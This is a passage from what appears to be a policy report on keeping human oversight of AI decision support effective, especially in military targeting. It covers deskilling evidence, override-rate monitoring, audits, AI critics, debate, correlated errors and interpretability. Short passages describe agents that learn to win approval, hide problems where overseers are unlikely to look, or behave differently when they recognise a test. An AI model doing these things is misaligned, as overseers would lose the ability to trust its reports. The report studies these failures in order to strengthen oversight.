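More systematic evidence comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks polyps on the screen during the examination, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

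The study wasn't randomised, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study, and two other studies found none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3%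 after. Either change could be due to chance.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients at one centre in Japan over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, but the doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But the Polish situation is the relevant one for an overseer, because someone who has to take over from a failed system will usually have been relying on it that week. The Polish doctors also regularly worked without AI, so alternating between assisted and unassisted work may not be enough to preserve skill.

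Hospitals would struggle to spot such a decline in one doctor's records. Reliably detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations in each period. At the average rate in the Polish study, one doctor would need almost five years to complete the first 820. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known answers would be much quicker.

Staff cuts can remove the ability to refuse even if the remaining staff keep their skills. If an organisation halves the number of reviewers but not the number of cases, each case gets half the time, although the procedure and the screen stay the same. Uber had moved from two operators per test car to one before the Tempe crash. Cuts can also affect people the overseer depends on, as happened with the Pentagon staff who helped maintain lists of protected sites.

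### What the override rate can reveal

An organisation should record what the system recommended, what the overseer saw, how long they took, what they decided and why, and whether the decision took effect. It should later add what turned out to be true. If only refusals require a written reason, approving is easier, so overseers should also give reasons for a random sample of approvals. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for some purposes. For example, an analyst noticed the change at the Minab school more than six years before the strike.

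The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. The table starts from the earlier worked example, in which 2% of recommendations are wrong, and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Override rate | Errors that get through, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.1% | 80 |
| The system stops making errors | 5.0% | 0 |
| Overseers become more reluctant to object | 1.6% | 133 |
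| The system's error rate rises to 10% | 10.5% | 400 |
| Overseers become more suspicious | 21.3% | 29 |

Overseers who wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs would still reject 5% of a perfect system's outputs. If their rejection rate falls almost to zero, something besides the system's accuracy must have changed, though managers may read the fall as a sign that the system has improved. Correct outputs may have become easier to recognise, but the overseers may also have stopped checking, begun to fear the consequences of refusing, or found that the override button doesn't work.

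The system may also have become better at winning approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. An agent could also hide problems where it predicts an overseer is unlikely to look.

A sudden rise in refusals may mean that the system has got worse, but new staff or a widely reported accident could also cause one. Seeded errors help to separate these causes. If overseers catch as many seeded errors as before and reject no more outputs known to be correct, the system or the cases it handles have probably changed.

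If 6.1% of decisions are normally overridden and cases are independent, the number of overrides in a day of 1,000 cases will rarely fall outside 38 to 84 by chance. A number outside that range is a reason to investigate. Managers should also look at the figures for each person and type of case.

### When to suspend a system

Like the limit on confirmed errors, the other rules for suspending a system should be in place before its first use, and the person on duty needs the authority to apply them. No published trial appears to have compared different rules, but some conditions are serious enough to justify stopping at once:

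- The stop or override control fails, in a drill or in real use.
- Someone confirms a serious error whose cause could affect other cases.
- The overseers' hit rate on seeded errors falls below the agreed minimum.
- There are too few trained people to review the cases or handle the refusals.
- Nobody can explain a sharp change in the override rate within a fixed time, such as two days.

A suspension can apply to just part of the system's work, such as proposals based on database entries older than a set age. If stopping the system entirely would be dangerous, as with a ship's gun during an attack, the crew can narrow its limits or take more manual control. Someone who is not accountable for the system's output should decide whether to resume, after seeing evidence that the fault is gone.

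### What an auditor should ask for

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a manager fails the tracing condition if the organisation names them as responsible but they can neither understand nor change the system. An organisation chart would not reveal this, so an auditor needs to watch people work as well as read documents.

Documents to request:

- The written order that lets the overseer stop the system, with the names of anyone whose permission they need first.
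- A description of the safe state for each use, with measured times for reaching it.
- The staffing plan for handling refused cases, compared with the number of refusals in a busy week.
- Override records that include reasons, delays, reversals by managers and later outcomes.
- Appraisals, bonus rules and disciplinary files that show what happened to people who refused, especially those who turned out to be wrong.
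- Results of seeded-error tests and of tests without AI, for each overseer.
- Records of past suspensions, including who ordered each one, who ended it and on what evidence.

Observations to make:

- Ask an overseer on an ordinary shift, without warning, to stop a test copy of the system. Time how long it takes and note whether they phone anyone first.
- Follow several real refusals to the end, and check that the strike, payment or treatment did not go ahead through another route.
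- Watch the team work without the system for a few hours, and see whether a backlog forms.
- Ask overseers in private when they last wanted to refuse and didn't, and why.
- Ask the person whom the organisation names as responsible to explain a recent error and to make a change that would prevent it from happening again.

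## Tools that would let people check more

An officer's authority to refuse a strike does little good if the officer cannot find out that the target is a clinic. Five kinds of tool could help overseers catch errors they now miss: checks on the data behind a recommendation, AI critics that argue against it, instruments that detect a model's aims, records that let people replay a decision, and shared tests for military software. Engineers could build some of these with existing methods, but others need a scientific advance.

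### Checking the source and age of every fact

A data check should show where each fact behind a recommendation came from and when someone last observed it. For the warehouse in the planned air strike, the screen might show that the label "ammunition store" comes from a satellite image taken in May 2021 and that nobody has confirmed it since. The date of the last edit is a poor substitute, because correcting a street name changes that date even if nobody has checked the building.

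Copied claims can also mislead. Suppose an analyst's summary from 2024 and a target list from 2025 both repeat the 2021 entry's claim that the building is an ammunition store. An officer sees three documents that agree, but only one person examined the building. The software therefore has to trace each claim to the original observation and count observations instead of documents.

It should then search for evidence against the recommendation. For the warehouse, it could check online maps, school and hospital registers and newer images for signs of civilian use, such as a play area. It should also list where it searched, because finding nothing is weak evidence in a town that nobody has mapped.

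Parts of this already exist. Maven has been able to flag inconsistent intelligence since the changes that followed the Minab strike. A trial with court files suggests how much checkable sources can help. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with a Los Angeles court that rules on debt claims when the person sued doesn't respond. They audited 188 cases the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case.

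The researchers built an assistant that finds relevant passages in the file and verifies them before writing a recommendation from them. It highlights each passage in the original document. If it finds too little evidence for a legal requirement, it flags the requirement for a person to examine. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

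That average includes cases where the assistant was right, so it doesn't show how many of the assistant's errors the students caught. A debt case is also easier to check than a target, because the evidence should all be in a file of about 55 pages. But targeting software could use the same rule on missing evidence. A target without a recent, dated observation would then fail the check even if nothing in the file contradicted its label.

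A search for contrary evidence also depends on people who collect it. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for reducing civilian harm called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

To test a data check, an air force could collect 500 buildings whose use has changed and 500 whose use hasn't, and give the software only the old entries and the sources it would normally search. Suppose the software catches 80% of the changed buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a database of 10,000 entries, 300 of them wrong, it would flag 240 wrong entries and 485 correct ones. At 20 minutes per flag, one analyst working six hours a day could review them all in about 40 days, which is little work if it prevents the bombing of even one school.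 The air force should also count how many flagged strikes its commanders hold back, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before Minab.

### Critics and debates

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in another system's recommendation and shows them to a person. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who can be a person or another model. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

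Experiments on debate in 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. An officer with 20 minutes and a thousand pages of intelligence is closer to the judge who can't read the text, because the officer has no time to find the important page.

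Two later experiments used human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Both compared debate with one-sided advice, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after each.

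| Judges | Debate | One-sided advice |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | 84.9% → 90.4% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

One-sided advice, which resembles what an officer gets from a decision support system today, did not make people more accurate in either experiment. But the comparison overstates debate's advantage. In the science experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, which a useful targeting system would not do. The people who saw a debate also started about ten points lower than those who got advice, so they had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differed by about nine points, which could be due to chance with only 80 to 90 people in each group.

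Even after a debate, people were wrong 30% of the time in one experiment and 42% in the other. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining separate votes from several people and giving more weight to confident votes. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help. An air force that tries this should therefore have its reviewers record their judgments separately.

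A single critique may help a judge about as much as a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

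Critics did not help in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in these pairings also did much less checking of their own when they had a critic's view, which they summarised instead of verifying. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the judges were not people. But the result suggests asking, before using a critic, whether it is better than the overseer at spotting errors and whether the overseer will check its claims.

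For the warehouse, a useful critic would write "the image from 3 February shows washing lines in the yard" and link to the image. The officer can check that in a minute, but can't check a vague criticism like "the intelligence picture is incomplete". A 200-word critique takes under a minute to read, while a debate of up to 600 words, the length Carro and colleagues used, takes two or three.

Other formats are at an earlier stage. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements together instead of arguing to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest AI judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept an AI system's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a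 false claim through. If each check passes 30% of false claims and the checks err independently, three checks together pass 2.7%, but three checks that consult the same outdated database might still pass 30%.

### When the critic makes the same mistake

The same problem affects critics. If critic and system both mistake clinics for depots, the officer sees two systems agree and has more reason to approve. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each system accepts, and r the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

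p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two systems each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 10 of every 1,000 false claims, but with an error correlation of 0.36, that number would rise to 42.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this with 15 openly available models that judged the same claims. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, even after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The 0.36 in the example is the average correlation they found between models from the same family, using probes that read the models' activations.

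Using a critic from a different developer helped very little. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would cut the 42 shared errors in the example to 33. In the actual data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A critic's accuracy mattered about as much as its independence.

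The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. Even a different type of system may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised software for grading written work. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the specialised graders.

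People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those 10 pairs, they also accept the true claim, so checking for contradictions reveals 6 of the 10 shared errors. But two systems that rely on the outdated warehouse entry would both accept "this is an ammunition store" and reject "this is not an ammunition store". The check would miss this error because each system's answers are consistent.

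For a critic in targeting, different evidence therefore matters more than a different model. The critic could be given new images and civilian records but not the original label, and describe the building before it receives the recommendation. An outdated database could then no longer cause errors in both systems, though this check won't help if the new evidence is also wrong.

An air force could test a critic by planting errors in a copy of the targeting system and having some officers review the cases with the critic and others without it. When Dong and colleagues planted errors in an AI panel's scores, their experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. If officers without the critic catch a similar share, the air force would need about 150 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. The air force should report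 errors from shared data separately, since a critic could raise the overall catch rate while catching none of them.

### Reading a model's aims before it acts

In April 2026 the cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz argued that a human in the loop gives false comfort because of an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what its overseer can understand before it acts. He called for more interpretability research, and for scientists to apply methods developed for studying human intentions to AI systems. Tools based on this work would show an overseer what a system is trying to achieve in time to stop it.

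This could matter for AI agents that plan their own steps. An agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might adopt the smaller goal of destroying a radar beside a hospital. If the agent wrote only "reducing the air-defence threat" in its plan, an instrument that detected the actual goal would let the officer question it.

A published reply supports interpretability research but objects to treating AI systems as if they had minds. It argues that words like "intention" may not correspond to anything inside a model, and that the Minab strike can be explained without a hidden aim. It proposes that militaries divide the work among small, specialised components, one of which might only check whether the data are out of date. They would test each component publicly under realistic conditions and use it only if it did better than the people who now do that work. The reply adds that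 a naval officer can answer for firing a missile without understanding its guidance software, but has to know how the missile performs and when it fails.

The reply is right about Minab. Reading a model's aims would not have revealed that the building was a school, whereas a test with outdated entries might have exposed the weakness. But its plan also has limits. The whole chain needs testing as well as the parts, because if a recommendation passes through five components that are each right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 90% of the time. Behavioural tests are also least reliable for agents that can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so an independent reading of aims would be most valuable for those agents.

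No one has a tool that can reliably read an agent's aims just before it acts. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, most of the teams that audited a model uncovered a goal that others had deliberately trained into it, without being told what it was. But those teams were studying a finished model in a laboratory, not an agent about to act.

An instrument for detecting a model's goals could be tested convincingly without settling whether machines have intentions. One team could train 40 models, half of them with a concealed goal. A second team, not told which were which, would use the instrument to predict what each model does in new situations. Its predictions would have to be better than those of a team that only watched the models' behaviour.

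The instrument would also need to raise very few false alarms. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a harmful hidden goal, and the instrument catches 90% of these plans but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 plans, it would flag 9 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. About 11 of every 12 flags would be false, so officers might soon stop checking them.

### Replaying a decision with one input changed

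After a bad strike, investigators need to know which input led the software to recommend it. A replayable record would save the documents and images the software used, the model version, its settings and instructions, and what appeared on the officer's screen. Investigators could rerun the case with a newer photograph, or without a particular database entry, and see whether the recommendation changes.

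Worledge and colleagues similarly changed the names of defendants in the debt cases to suggest a different race or gender, and the assistant's accuracy did not meaningfully change. The test looked for bias across many cases, but the same method can help explain a single decision.

Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so one replay proves little. Investigators should first run the unchanged case perhaps 20 times. If the software recommends the strike in 18 of those runs, but in only 3 of 20 without the database entry, the entry clearly mattered. If the software still recommends the strike about as often without the entry, investigators would have to remove inputs in pairs, in case another document was enough by itself. A file with ten inputs has 45 pairs, and software can test them all quickly.

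The officer's decision is harder to replay, because the officer now knows what happened. Investigators can instead give the file to officers who don't know the case, and show the age of the intelligence to a randomly chosen half. If that half approves the strike far less often than the other half, the original screen probably contributed to the mistake.

Most of this needs only storage, version control and a contract that requires the supplier to keep old models available. To check that the records are complete, an outside team could try to reproduce 100 past recommendations. It could also try to identify the altered input in cases where someone had secretly changed one.

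Such records could also help settle whether AI makes strikes safer, which the Somalia figures could not show. If each strike record included whether AI had proposed the target, researchers with security clearance could compare those strikes with similar ones where it had not.

### Shared tests for military decision support

When military units and suppliers test targeting software separately, each has to build its own cases, and nobody can compare the results. A shared test set would give every system the same case files, with answers from independent investigations. The files should contain the reports, dates and contradictions that officers face, as well as images. Some should have no reliable answer, so that testers can see whether the software reports uncertainty.

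Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that the Pentagon has no systematic framework for benchmarking AI. Existing defence tests mostly cover narrow subjects such as cybersecurity, and leave out targeting and combining intelligence from different sources.

Maven shows why the cases should come from many places. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reported in April 2026 that Maven's image-recognition software initially had suitable training data only from earlier American operations, mainly in Afghanistan. When the military used the software to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022, it did not work well until it was trained on images of Ukraine. A test set with separate results for each region could have revealed this weakness before the war.

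Preparing 3,000 cases, with two analysts spending 20 minutes each on every case, would take about 330 working days of analyst time, or a month for 16 analysts. This excludes the investigations needed to establish what each building actually was, which would probably cost far more. An independent body should keep most of the cases secret, so that suppliers can't train on them and enemies can't learn which disguises work. It should also replace the cases regularly.

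The scores would be useful only if they predicted errors in real work. To check this, the body could rank several systems on the test and then run them on live intelligence without showing their output to decision-makers. If the system with the best score made the most mistakes on live cases, the test would need changing.

### ARI's proposals: five seconds and a certificate

ARI wants Congress to set two requirements that don't depend on any of these tools. A person would have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Suppliers would have to show that an AI system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract for it.

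ARI bases the five-second rule on research into how quickly people understand a changing situation, including a laboratory study of drivers. It says people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding, and gain little after seven. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that have to react immediately would be exempt.

The rule would not have changed the planned strike on the warehouse, because the weapon isn't autonomous and the approving officer already has far more than five seconds. The 20-second reviews reported in Gaza were also four times as long as the five-second minimum. The rule might help with a weapon that selects and attacks vehicles by itself, since someone could notice a bus. But ARI also argues that operators with ten seconds or less can't meaningfully override a system, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of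 five. ARI describes the rule as a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it.

The exemption could exclude some of the cases that motivated the rule. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered launchers to "ready" to prepare them, and the system fired automatically and destroyed an American jet. Five seconds and a separate approval might have prevented this, but an air-defence system like Patriot would probably be exempt. The exemption exists for a good reason, since a missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers more than three kilometres in five seconds.

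A longer minimum review time for planned strikes would do more. CW Pakistan cites a CSIS estimate that the American campaign in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. A 20-minute minimum would have required 17 to 28 reviewers working six hours a day, and 56 for the 1,000 targets of the first day. It would not have delayed strikes on most fixed targets, because planners could have reviewed them in the weeks before the war. At Minab, such a review would have helped only if someone had ordered a new image. Requiring a list of completed checks would therefore be better than requiring a minimum time, because an officer can let the time pass without checking anything.

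Certification could have affected the warehouse strike earlier, at the purchasing stage. ARI wants each system to come with a "model card" listing the gaps in its training data, the settings in which it has passed tests, the ways it fails and the uses to avoid. If the tests had included outdated database entries, the card might have included a warning that the software repeats old labels with high confidence, and the air force could have demanded a date check before buying it. But the card would not have corrected the entry or ensured that a commander read the warning.

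Certification would add nothing to the time each strike takes, but it could delay new systems by weeks or months. That conflicts with the Pentagon's goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release. A standing test set would shorten the delay. The certificate would also have to expire after major updates, because it would no longer describe the software in use.

The explainability standard needs care, since a supplier could meet it with heatmaps that don't help people catch errors. ARI also argues that a system's design largely determines the conditions for overseeing it once it is in use. The dozens of changes to Maven after Minab suggest that a determined buyer can still improve a system already in use, although those changes came too late to protect the school.

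*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article for Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and report publicly after grave civilian harm, even though Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 strikes in Iran. Such a rule could not have saved the school in Minab, but it might have protected other buildings with outdated entries. The pause could apply only to fixed targets that nobody had recently confirmed, so urgent defensive strikes could continue.

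### Which tools are closest to use

The ranking below puts first the tools that an armed force could start using soonest.

| Rank | Tool | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source and age checks | Cited sources in a court trial; new flags in Maven | Engineering, and staff to keep the data current |
| 2 | Replayable records | Ordinary logs; tests that change one input | Engineering, and access to old model versions |
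| 3 | Shared test sets | Civilian benchmarks; a few narrow defence tests | Engineering and much expert labour; for general-purpose agents, better science on whether tests predict behaviour |
| 4 | AI critics | Promising experiments on civilian questions | Trials with officers, and a scientific advance in making errors independent |
| 5 | Instruments that read aims | Laboratory audits of planted goals | A scientific advance |

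Critics could move up the ranking quickly for narrow tasks, such as finding a recent photograph that contradicts a label, because an officer can check the result. They are much further from judging whether an attack would be proportionate, where no source document settles the question and the officer may not be able to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive. Shared test sets should still come before critics, because an armed force needs cases with known answers to find out whether a critic helps its officers or only makes them more confident.
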